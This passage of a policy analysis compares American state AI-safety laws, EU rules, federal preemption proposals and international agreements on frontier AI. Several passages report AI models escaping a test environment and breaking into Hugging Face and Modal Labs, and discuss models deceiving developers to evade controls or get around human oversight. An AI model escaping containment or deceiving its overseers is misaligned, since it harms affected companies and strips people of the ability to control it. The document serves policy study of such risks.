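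Both laws concern catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Both laws exclude lawful activity by the federal government, which leaves a gap for military use like the one in the AI Act.

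The California and New York laws both require a large developer to publish a safety framework explaining how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased model weights. The developer must then follow that framework, but neither law sets a limit on acceptable risk or requires a particular safeguard. Because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has an incentive to keep its promises vague. Bullock says xAI complies in California with a "barebones" document that describes its practices in general terms. New York may find it easier to challenge such a document, because its law requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", a phrase that California's law doesn't include.

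California requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York requires a report within 72 hours of the developer having good reason to believe an incident happened. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, covering the theft of model weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, and other harm only if it amounts to a catastrophe. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and the developer was not testing for deception.

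OpenAI might not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in under this definition. Public accounts mention no deaths or injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. The case for reporting would depend on whether the models deceived OpenAI when they escaped the test environment or merely found a flaw in its software.

State law is clearer than EU law about the use of models inside the company. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months. In California, it can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the state's Office of Emergency Services, while in New York a new office in the Department of Financial Services has to agree to the change. The summaries are confidential, and neither law makes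 a developer wait for approval before it uses a model internally.

**Whistleblowers.** SB 53 bars retaliation against employees who work on safety risks and report a specific and substantial danger, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and monthly updates on any investigation. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This is far more useful to an engineer in San Francisco than the EU's protection. New York's final law has no whistleblower section.

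The table compares the two laws with the EU's rules for its most capable models.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold | None | $500 million for most duties | $500 million for most duties |
| Duty to reduce risk | Yes, under Article 55 | Only as the company's own framework promises | Only as the company's own framework promises |
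| Safety framework | Signatories send it to the AI Office | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions |
| Report on each new model | Full report to the AI Office | Public summary | Public summary |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Internal use | Disputed | Framework and regular summaries | Framework and regular summaries |
| Whistleblowers | EU protection, strongest for people working in the EU | Specific protection for safety staff | No specific protection |
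| Power to withdraw a model | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Enforcement | Since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

For a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum European fine is $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for one violation. California's fines alone will rarely change a large company's decisions. Bad publicity might, because customers, journalists and rivals can compare what the developer promised with what happened. SB 53 also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the attorney general can sue over a misleading claim without proving that the model is dangerous.

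### Where the American wording came from

Like the EU's Code of Practice, the two laws use safety frameworks, protect unreleased weights and cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But neither law mentions the EU. SB 53's findings refer to a working group that Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047, and to frameworks that leading developers had published voluntarily. The Code's drafters also drew on those frameworks, so the similarities could have arisen without either side copying the other.

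Some of the differences suggest that European influence was small. Neither state adopted the EU's compute threshold or its concern with harmful manipulation. California also did not grant OpenAI's request to accept the Code as a substitute. SB 53 lets developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent rule only if that rule is federal, and New York's law does the same.

European rules could have a small influence on both laws through international standards. Both laws require a developer's framework to explain how the developer takes account of "international standards". From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must also recommend whether to update the definitions in the state's law, taking account of thresholds in international standards. If Europe's test methods became an international standard, they could enter American law through these clauses, though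 neither clause obliges a state to adopt them.

Copying among American lawmakers is much easier to trace. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes the RAISE Act as building on "California's recently adopted framework". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the amendments as aligning the act more closely with California. Illinois lawmakers passed a similar bill in 2026 and added independent audits. According to Bullock, a House draft published that June took some of its transparency rules almost word for word from SB 53.

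New York signed its law less than three months after California did, whereas Yadav found a median gap of two years for foreign copies of the GDPR. An advocate who wanted other American governments to adopt a clause would therefore have done better to put it in SB 53 than in the Code. Advocates had direct access to that bill. A California Legislature analysis lists two AI safety campaign groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, among its sponsors.

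### What the states gave up

Both laws became weaker before they passed. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law has no such requirement. According to a later California Legislature analysis, legislators also reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made assessments of internal use confidential.

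New York made larger concessions. The version of its bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned a developer from releasing a model that it judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was close to a duty to mitigate, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final law does not include the ban. Andrews attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, while the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) presents the result as a victory over millions of dollars of lobbying. Both descriptions are fair, since the industry narrowed the law but did not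 stop it.

New York kept one advantage over California. Its new office can write regulations and consider additional reporting requirements without new legislation. Large developers must also register with the office and pay its running costs, so it does not compete with schools and hospitals for funding, as the AI Office does with farming and defence. The penalty for failing to register is only $1,000 a day, plus the unpaid costs.

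### The threat of preemption

Congress could preempt these state laws. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In July 2025, the Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December, President Trump issued an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered too burdensome.

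An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The federal government would have to convince a court that the law violated the Constitution or conflicted with federal law, and Congress had passed no frontier AI law for SB 53 to conflict with. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. The order may still have discouraged legislators elsewhere, particularly in states that need the federal money.

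The more serious threat came with an offer of federal duties in return. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares it with the state laws. The draft kept California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents but did not require anyone to have been harmed, so it would have been more likely to cover the Hugging Face break-in. The draft left out the clause on deceptive models. Fines could reach $1 million for each day a violation lasted.

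The draft also required large developers to hire a licensed auditor within a year of the law's passage and every six months after that. The auditor would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate and whether it had followed its own framework. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, would license the auditors and receive $100 million a year. Bullock thinks this would work better than the Illinois law, which lets developers choose and pay their auditors without detailed rules about who qualifies. That arrangement would give auditors who want repeat business a reason to be lenient. But Bullock found that the federal draft did not clearly require developers to fix the problems an auditor found.

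In return, for three years states would lose the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office described the California, New York and Illinois laws as "federalized" and said state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn today's minimum rules into a maximum.

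The scope of the ban was unclear. The draft defined development to include training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice, and cites a Supreme Court case in which federal law barred California from regulating how slaughterhouses operated. The state instead banned the sale of meat from animals treated in a certain way, and the Court struck down the sales ban because in practice it regulated the slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, a state could not get around preemption by banning the sale of models that had not passed a particular test during training.

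Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. The main loss would be the laws that states might otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the dangers may be harder to deny. But state laws cannot easily support a regulator whose work is technically demanding, and the federal government needs time to build one. The balance depends on whether Congress would later strengthen its own law. If it would not, a three-year ban on state laws could leave the whole country with the rules of 2026.

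Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill includes audits, incident reports and risk assessments, and one of its aims is national uniformity. The bill text posted by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), closely follows California's definition of catastrophic risk. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and lists no later action.

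Meanwhile, senators were discussing stronger powers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a September Reuters report about talks between Ted Cruz, the Republican majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Cruz had criticised Europe for requiring prior approval, but he was now negotiating a power to block releases, which is not a routine step under the AI Act.

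The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. By mid-September the negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests and how much power the government should have. Advocates could not yet judge whether a federal duty of care was worth the loss of state laws, because the duty might be a strict legal standard or a phrase that courts rarely enforced.

### Congress after the midterms

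Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027 in the November 2026 midterms. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think this could bring a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties with Europe, but they do not expect it to end the patchwork of state laws.

The newer proposals, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and the outline of a separate SAFE AI Act, would set minimum federal duties and let states keep stronger rules. If Congress set a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. This removes safety groups' main objection to the June draft. But companies would still have to follow several sets of rules, so the industry would lose much of what it wanted from a federal law.

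Neither party can pass what it wants alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will still need Republican support, and overriding a veto by President Trump takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Republicans can no longer pass broad preemption without Democratic votes. The most likely outcomes are therefore a compromise that includes some preemption, or no federal law at all. Any bill that has not passed by early January, including the FRONTIER Act, must start again in the new Congress.

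Even a strong law would depend on Trump's officials to enforce it until January 2029. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would have run the June draft's system, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. The administration became more interested in these concerns after the announcement of Mythos. On 2 June Trump signed an order creating reviews of new frontier models, but they are voluntary and give officials no power over a company that declines.

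### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

In November 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a federal law that would go well beyond SB 53. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls for compulsory risk assessments, tests by outsiders and evaluators who work inside the companies. The government could block a training run it considered too risky. A developer that had built a much more capable model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help create its successor. Amodei does not support a general pause.

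The waiting period would directly limit internal use, which no state law does and the AI Act may not do either. It would give evaluators time to look for hidden flaws before a model could pass them on to the next one. It would be hard to enforce, because engineers use AI for many small tasks and someone would have to decide which ones count as building the next model. Evaluators inside the company could help, since they could see how staff used the model.

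Axios reported in December that David Sacks, who advises Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". Capture usually means that a regulator ends up serving the companies it supervises. The worry here is that Anthropic would help write rules that it already follows and its rivals do not, and that smaller companies could not afford to comply. Anthropic does have an interest, because a duty to run tests costs less for a company that already runs them.

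The details of a law affect this risk more than who proposed it. SB 53 does little to keep out start-ups, because most of its duties begin at $500 million in revenue. A power to block training could do much more to keep them out, especially if officials relied on the leading developers to tell them which methods were safe. But it would also apply to Anthropic, which trains some of the most capable models. Advocates can reduce the risk by keeping small developers exempt, letting independent experts design the tests and preventing companies from choosing their own evaluators. Rejecting every rule that a large company supports would be a poor safeguard, because companies could then block a good law by endorsing it.

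### Speed, strength and durability

States have moved faster than the EU. California's SB 53 was in force 15 months after Newsom vetoed its predecessor, whereas the EU took more than five years to reach enforceable rules for frontier developers. Congress has been slower than both, though the events of 2026 prompted more serious federal proposals in six months than had appeared in the previous years.

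The state laws are much weaker than the EU's, which changes the comparison in the earlier expected-value model. In that model, a percentage point on a US duty was worth 0.00378 R and a point on an equivalent EU duty was worth 0.0012 R. If, for illustration, a duty to publish and follow one's own framework prevents a third as much harm as a duty to reduce risk, the US figure falls to 0.00126 R, almost the same as the EU figure. A 25% chance that Congress cancels the state duty without replacing it would lower the US figure further, to about 0.00095 R.

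These figures suggest that working in Brussels can be as worthwhile for advocates as working in Sacramento, but they are less informative about Washington. A federal duty of care with real power to block releases could be worth at least the original American figure. It would also be harder to pass, so advocates have to weigh a small chance of a strong law against a larger chance of a weak one. SB 53 is still worth having because its reports on internal use could give later legislators evidence that only the companies have now.

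EU law is better protected than state law against sudden cancellation. No higher legislature can displace the AI Act, and its frontier duties survived the AI Omnibus. Congress could preempt a state law with a few lines in an unrelated bill, as it almost did in 2025. But state laws get some protection from their wider support. Many people who defend state authority care about child safety or consumer rights rather than catastrophic risk, which gives safety advocates allies they often lack in Brussels.

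### Do the two routes compete?

European and American work compete for money more than for people. A foundation can spend the same $1 million in either place, but an expert on EU administrative law would not usually make a good lobbyist in Albany. Technical research can serve both. A reliable test of whether a model can get around human oversight would help the AI Office assess a Model Report and help California's attorney general check whether a company had followed its framework.

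A duty in one place can also make the same duty cheaper to meet elsewhere. Suppose a developer spends $30 million a year on tests and security to comply with EU law, and an American bill requiring the same work would add $3 million in paperwork. Defeating the bill would save only that $3 million, so the developer has much less reason to fight it than if it weren't already doing the work. OpenAI's use of one framework for both California and the Code fits this account. But if a bill would delay a major release at a cost of $150 million, the developer's European duties would hardly weaken its opposition.

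New York's experience shows the same limit. After California passed its law, New York could pass a very similar one, but without the proposed ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. California's law made a second law easier to accept, but it also gave opponents a weaker text to demand in place of New York's original bill. Companies that already meet California's requirements may likewise ask the EU to accept them as sufficient, and advocates in Brussels would then have to defend the duty to mitigate against an American precedent.

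The two routes are most useful together, because each insures against the other's failure. If a US duty had a 60% chance of surviving, an EU duty had a 50% chance of being enforced, and the two were independent, there would be an 80% chance that at least one worked. They are probably not fully independent, because an American government hostile to state laws might also pressure the Commission. Even so, a developer that persuaded Congress to override SB 53 would still have to report to the AI Office on the models it sells in Europe. If instead the Commission failed to enforce the Act, the company would still be bound by its promises in California.

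## International agreements as a route to binding duties

European and American laws do not cover some of the AI work that could do the most damage. Neither the AI Act nor California's SB 53 applies to a model that a Chinese company trains for the Chinese army and never sells abroad. A developer that obeys both laws may also fear losing to a competitor that obeys neither. Governments could address both problems through an international agreement, since each can regulate its own companies and command its own armed forces.

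### What only governments could agree on

The AI Office loses most of its influence over a Chinese developer if the company stops selling in Europe. Under an international agreement, China would enforce the duty on its own developers, and the United States would enforce it on OpenAI and Anthropic. Governments can also make promises about military projects. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement gave neither country a way to check the other's compliance, but it covered a subject that no European product rule could have.

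An agreement might also reduce the fear of falling behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by acting selfishly although both would do better by cooperating. Countries face the same problem. The next table uses invented points to show how well two countries do in each quarter of a year, depending on whether they pace AI development or race.

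| | Country B paces | Country B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A paces** | 3 points each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Country A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 point each |

Whatever B does, A gains a point by racing. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

Now suppose they agree to pace for two years, and each will start racing again if it catches the other cheating. If both keep the agreement, each gets 24 points over the eight quarters. A country that cheats from the start gets 23 points if the other catches it after five quarters, but 26 if the other takes six. In this example, the agreement removes the reason to cheat only if each country can detect cheating within five quarters. If a lead of a few months were enough to dominate the other country permanently, even five quarters would be too slow.

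### Why agreements are slow and often weak

Countries can refuse to join a treaty, so the most reluctant one can demand a weaker text. For frontier AI, the United States and China have the most power to do this because an agreement without either one would leave out many of the leading developers.

Governments then have to ratify what they signed. In the United States, a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, or 67 votes if every senator takes part. A president can make some agreements without the Senate, but the next president can usually cancel them as easily. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and the United States and China have signed but not ratified it.

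Verification may be harder for AI than for most weapons. Inspectors could find large data centres by their size and electricity use, and could count the chips inside. But the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and armies would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors check which they are doing. Developers also keep learning to train capable models with less computing power, so a limit on computing power may no longer cover every dangerous model a year later.

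Countries can also leave treaties. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Withdrawal at least gives other countries warning, unlike secret cheating.

Governments can act quickly when they ask little of one another. They adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, and it took effect the following month. It requires countries to tell others about accidents that could spread radiation across borders, but does not limit what reactors they build. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons and provides for inspections. Governments negotiated it throughout the 1980s, and it took effect only in 1997.

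### What existing agreements require of developers

None of the main international instruments on AI places an enforceable duty directly on a frontier developer.

| Instrument | Who takes part | Legal force | Enforceable duty on a frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Signatories include the EU, the United States and Britain | Binds governments that ratify it, once it is in force | No, except through national law |
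| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Political statement | No |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 20 companies | Voluntary promises | No |
| G7 code of conduct (2023) | G7 governments and companies that volunteer | Voluntary | No |
| G20 AI principles (2019) | G20 members | Political statement | No |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue (2025) | Independent scientists on the panel; all UN members in the dialogue | Advisory | No |

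The Council of Europe convention comes closest to creating binding duties. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation with 46 member countries, separate from the EU. Its convention requires governments to assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But Article 3 lets each government choose between applying the convention's rules to private companies and taking "other appropriate measures". It also excludes national defence and lets governments exempt national security.

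The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to take effect. Parties must report on what they have done to carry it out, but the convention has no regulator that could fine a company, and a government can leave with about three months' notice. When the EU signed, it decided to carry out the convention through the AI Act and other existing laws, so the convention gives frontier developers no new duties in Europe.

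The strongest promise about catastrophic risk is in the Seoul commitments, in which companies said they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. The Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was among the original sixteen signatories, yet a Future of Life Institute comparison in 2025 listed no safety framework for it. Political support for the summits has also been unreliable. China signed the statement from the February 2025 Paris summit, but the United States and Britain did not.

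The G7 code of conduct asks companies to test advanced models, secure them and report incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they follow the code. This makes companies easier to compare, but answering is voluntary. The G20 has done less. Reuters' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* (2026) reports Andrew Bailey's warning that G20 members lack systems to manage the deployment of advanced models. Bailey chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation. He also raised the risks of frontier AI in his August letter, *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026).

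The United Nations has the widest membership. In 2025 its General Assembly set up a panel of 40 scientists to summarise the evidence on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. Neither can give orders to a company, and both deal only with non-military AI. At the General Assembly in September 2026, Canada and 19 other countries called for stronger oversight, while the United States rejected any push to regulate, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

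### The employees' letter of July 2026

A week after OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, including technical methods and new institutions. The full text appears in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a newsletter post that supports the letter.

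The letter's signatories were not yet asking for a slowdown. As Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the tools were meant for use if a slowdown became necessary. This helped the letter attract people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. One was Dean Ball, a policy writer known for his worries about locking in bad rules, who now works at OpenAI. He said he did not know whether slowing down would be necessary, but thought it negligent not to have a plan. He also thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

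The letter had 1,224 signatures when thezvi wrote about it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. An early count, using employee numbers from LinkedIn, found that about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, but no one from xAI.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, thought the letter understated the danger. He doubted that security measures or oversight could contain a self-improving superintelligent system. On that view, tools for pacing AI would be useful only if governments used them to stop development before anyone built such a system.

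The letter suggests that people inside the companies want governments to act, but it is weaker evidence that governments will. It was also addressed only to Washington, so it does not show whether Chinese developers would accept similar limits. American companies do not all agree either. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Dario Amodei called for pacing in September, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied that competition already gives companies a reason to build AI safely. A voluntary arrangement among companies could fail if Meta stayed out, which is a reason to involve governments.

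### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada made the most concrete proposal of 2026 for a new institution. In September its AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed a "technology stability board" with other G7 ministers, a few days after raising the issue with G20 countries. The board would evaluate AI models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney suggested modelling it on the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired.

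The G20 created the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the financial crisis. The United States, China and the EU all take part. The board recommends standards and checks whether members adopt them, but it cannot fine a bank. National regulators have to put the standards into law. An AI board with the same powers would be quick to set up because it would not need a treaty, but its standards would bind developers only in countries that wrote them into law.

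Solomon's idea of testing models before release goes further than the Financial Stability Board, which does not examine a bank's products before they go on sale. An AI board would need staff who could test models, as well as secure access to models that had not been released. Governments would also have to decide what happened when a model failed. The EU's AI Office could treat the result as a reason to open its own evaluation, but the US government had no general law allowing it to block the release.

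Governments also have to decide who belongs to the board and who leads it. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI had proposed a forum for countries to set standards together, and that Carney also compared it to the Financial Stability Board. Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind reportedly wanted the United States to lead any such effort. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, described a consensus on aligning standards "between the democracies". A board of democracies could agree more quickly, but it would leave out China and do little to reassure companies that fear Chinese competition.

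Canada has little power to secure a binding international agreement by itself. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a private meeting of policy specialists in Ottawa, where some participants hoped that Canada would lead a group of medium-sized countries. Others doubted that a call from Carney to pause AI development would have any effect. A group that included the EU would have more influence, because it could offer or withhold access to a much larger market.

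Three non-profits and their allies asked EU leaders in November to back the board, but governments had not created it by early December. On 3 December Solomon told reporters that something had to be set up very quickly, as Karadeglija (2026) reports in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*.

### Brussels, Washington and Beijing

The EU renewed its push for a global AI pact after the US midterms, hoping that a weaker President Trump and public anger at technology companies would make agreement easier. Uuk, citing a Financial Times report, says the Commission is pursuing the pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Commissioner Virkkunen argued that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in often cross borders and are likely to recur. Commission President von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global governance with Congress but expected it to take time.

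Congress can pass domestic laws and fund testing, but only the president can negotiate a treaty, and Trump will be in office until January 2029. A more sympathetic Congress could therefore help an agreement take effect but could not start one. European leaders have not treated the matter as an emergency. António Costa, who chairs their meetings, stressed international cooperation in Dublin on 13 November, but said the EU would return to the subject in February 2027, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Much of the meeting was about investment, including around €30 billion for seven large AI computing centres.

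The United States has been building a different kind of agreement through Pax Silica, an alliance it leads on the supply chain for AI, including chips. The US government wanted to turn the alliance into a wider economic security pact and have members endorse it in San Francisco on 15 November. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU countries objected to vague definitions, language about superintelligence and possible limits on their freedom to regulate.

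A supply-chain pact does not by itself require anyone to test a model, but it could make a later safety agreement easier to verify, because the countries that make advanced chips could help track where those chips go. However, China would be unlikely to trust monitoring by an alliance that it saw as an attempt to contain it.

China officially favours global rules made through the UN. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 said that every country has an equal right to develop AI and opposed using technological advantages to hold others back. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. An action plan published at the same time called for risk testing and sharing information about threats. None of this required Chinese developers to limit training or accept foreign inspection.

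China has reasons both to accept and to refuse a pacing agreement. It would gain if American developers slowed down, and it is as exposed as anyone to an AI system that nobody can control. But a freeze would preserve the American lead, and China would probably ask for easier access to advanced chips in return. American politicians who regard those chips as a military asset would find that hard to accept. A duty to share information about accidents would require much smaller concessions from both countries.

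### What EU law could contribute

Negotiators could take several parts of an agreement from the AI Act and its Code of Practice, including a definition of a general-purpose model, a compute threshold, a list of four catastrophic risks and a format for safety reports. An EU regulator is already using these rules, so other governments can see which ones cause trouble before they adopt them. For example, a definition that proves easy to evade in Europe would probably be easy to evade in a treaty too.

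The EU can also borrow from international bodies. Both the AI Act and the Council of Europe convention closely follow the OECD's definition of an AI system. Article 56 of the Act requires the AI Office to take account of international approaches when it helps draw up codes of practice. A standard from Canada's proposed board could therefore enter the next Code of Practice without an amendment to the Act. Advocates who want a particular test in both the board's standards and the Code could propose it to the board and the AI Office in the same year.

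But other governments may suspect that a European proposal is meant to export European rules. American politicians already describe EU law as foreign interference. The Commission would also find it awkward to resist an American pact on the grounds that it limits the EU's freedom to regulate, while asking Americans to accept a text based on the AI Act. The compute threshold could cause an early dispute, because California and New York use 10^26 operations, and insisting on the EU's 10^25 would mean asking American legislators to cover models they had chosen to leave out.

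The EU could reduce the suspicion by letting Canada or Japan propose the text, and by accepting rules that have the same effect as its own but different wording. But an agreement as weak as California's law would give companies another argument against the duty to reduce risk that EU law places on them.

The earlier expected-value model can show how much easier EU law would have to be to influence than a treaty for work on EU law to be the better choice. Suppose, with invented figures, that a treaty duty had a 40% chance of enforcement, covered 80% of catastrophic risk and reached 90% of developers' worldwide activity. Raising its chance of adoption by one percentage point would be worth 0.01 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.00288 R, or 2.4 times as much as the same increase for the EU duty. If half of the danger had passed before the treaty took effect, it would be worth 0.00144 R, only 1.2 times as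 much. A small group of specialists probably has far more influence over an EU guideline than over a treaty between the United States and China. Work on a European rule that a treaty might copy would count towards both the EU duty and the treaty.

### A shared duty to report incidents

Incident reporting is a good candidate for a first agreement, because governments could exchange warnings without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable. The table shows what they would need to do this.

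| What a shared duty needs | What the EU already has | What governments would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| A rule on who reports | Providers of models presumed to carry systemic risk, above 10^25 operations | Which threshold to use, and whether armies report |
| A definition of an incident | A definition based on serious harm | Whether to include escapes and near misses |
| A deadline | 2 to 15 days for signatories to the Code | A single deadline that binds every developer |
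| A common form | The Code's list of what a report contains | Shared categories, so that officials can compare reports |
| Someone to receive reports | The AI Office | An equivalent office in every country |
| Permission to share them | Article 78 of the AI Act, which allows exchanges with foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements | The confidentiality agreements themselves |
| A response to silence | Information requests and fines for companies | What to do about a government that hides an incident |

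The Financial Stability Board set a precedent for the common form in 2025, when it published a standard format for financial firms to report cyberattacks and other operational failures. National regulators can adopt the format in whole or in part.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how such a duty might work. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose. Under a shared system, it would report the attack to its national authority, which would send technical details to its counterparts in other countries. Each authority would ask the developers in its country to search their records for matching activity. OpenAI would find the match and report it, and every participating government would learn of the software flaw that the models had used to escape. Axios reports that the models also broke into a second company, Modal Labs, so a fast warning could have helped more than one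 victim.

EU law provides much of the paperwork for sharing AI incident reports internationally, but not the cooperation between governments. A report about an unknown software flaw would be useful to a foreign intelligence service, and one about an escaped prototype would reveal the prototype's capabilities. Governments might therefore begin by sharing only a short warning and the details others need to protect themselves, rather than the full report. They could make reporting voluntary for military systems, as the nuclear accident convention does for accidents with nuclear weapons.
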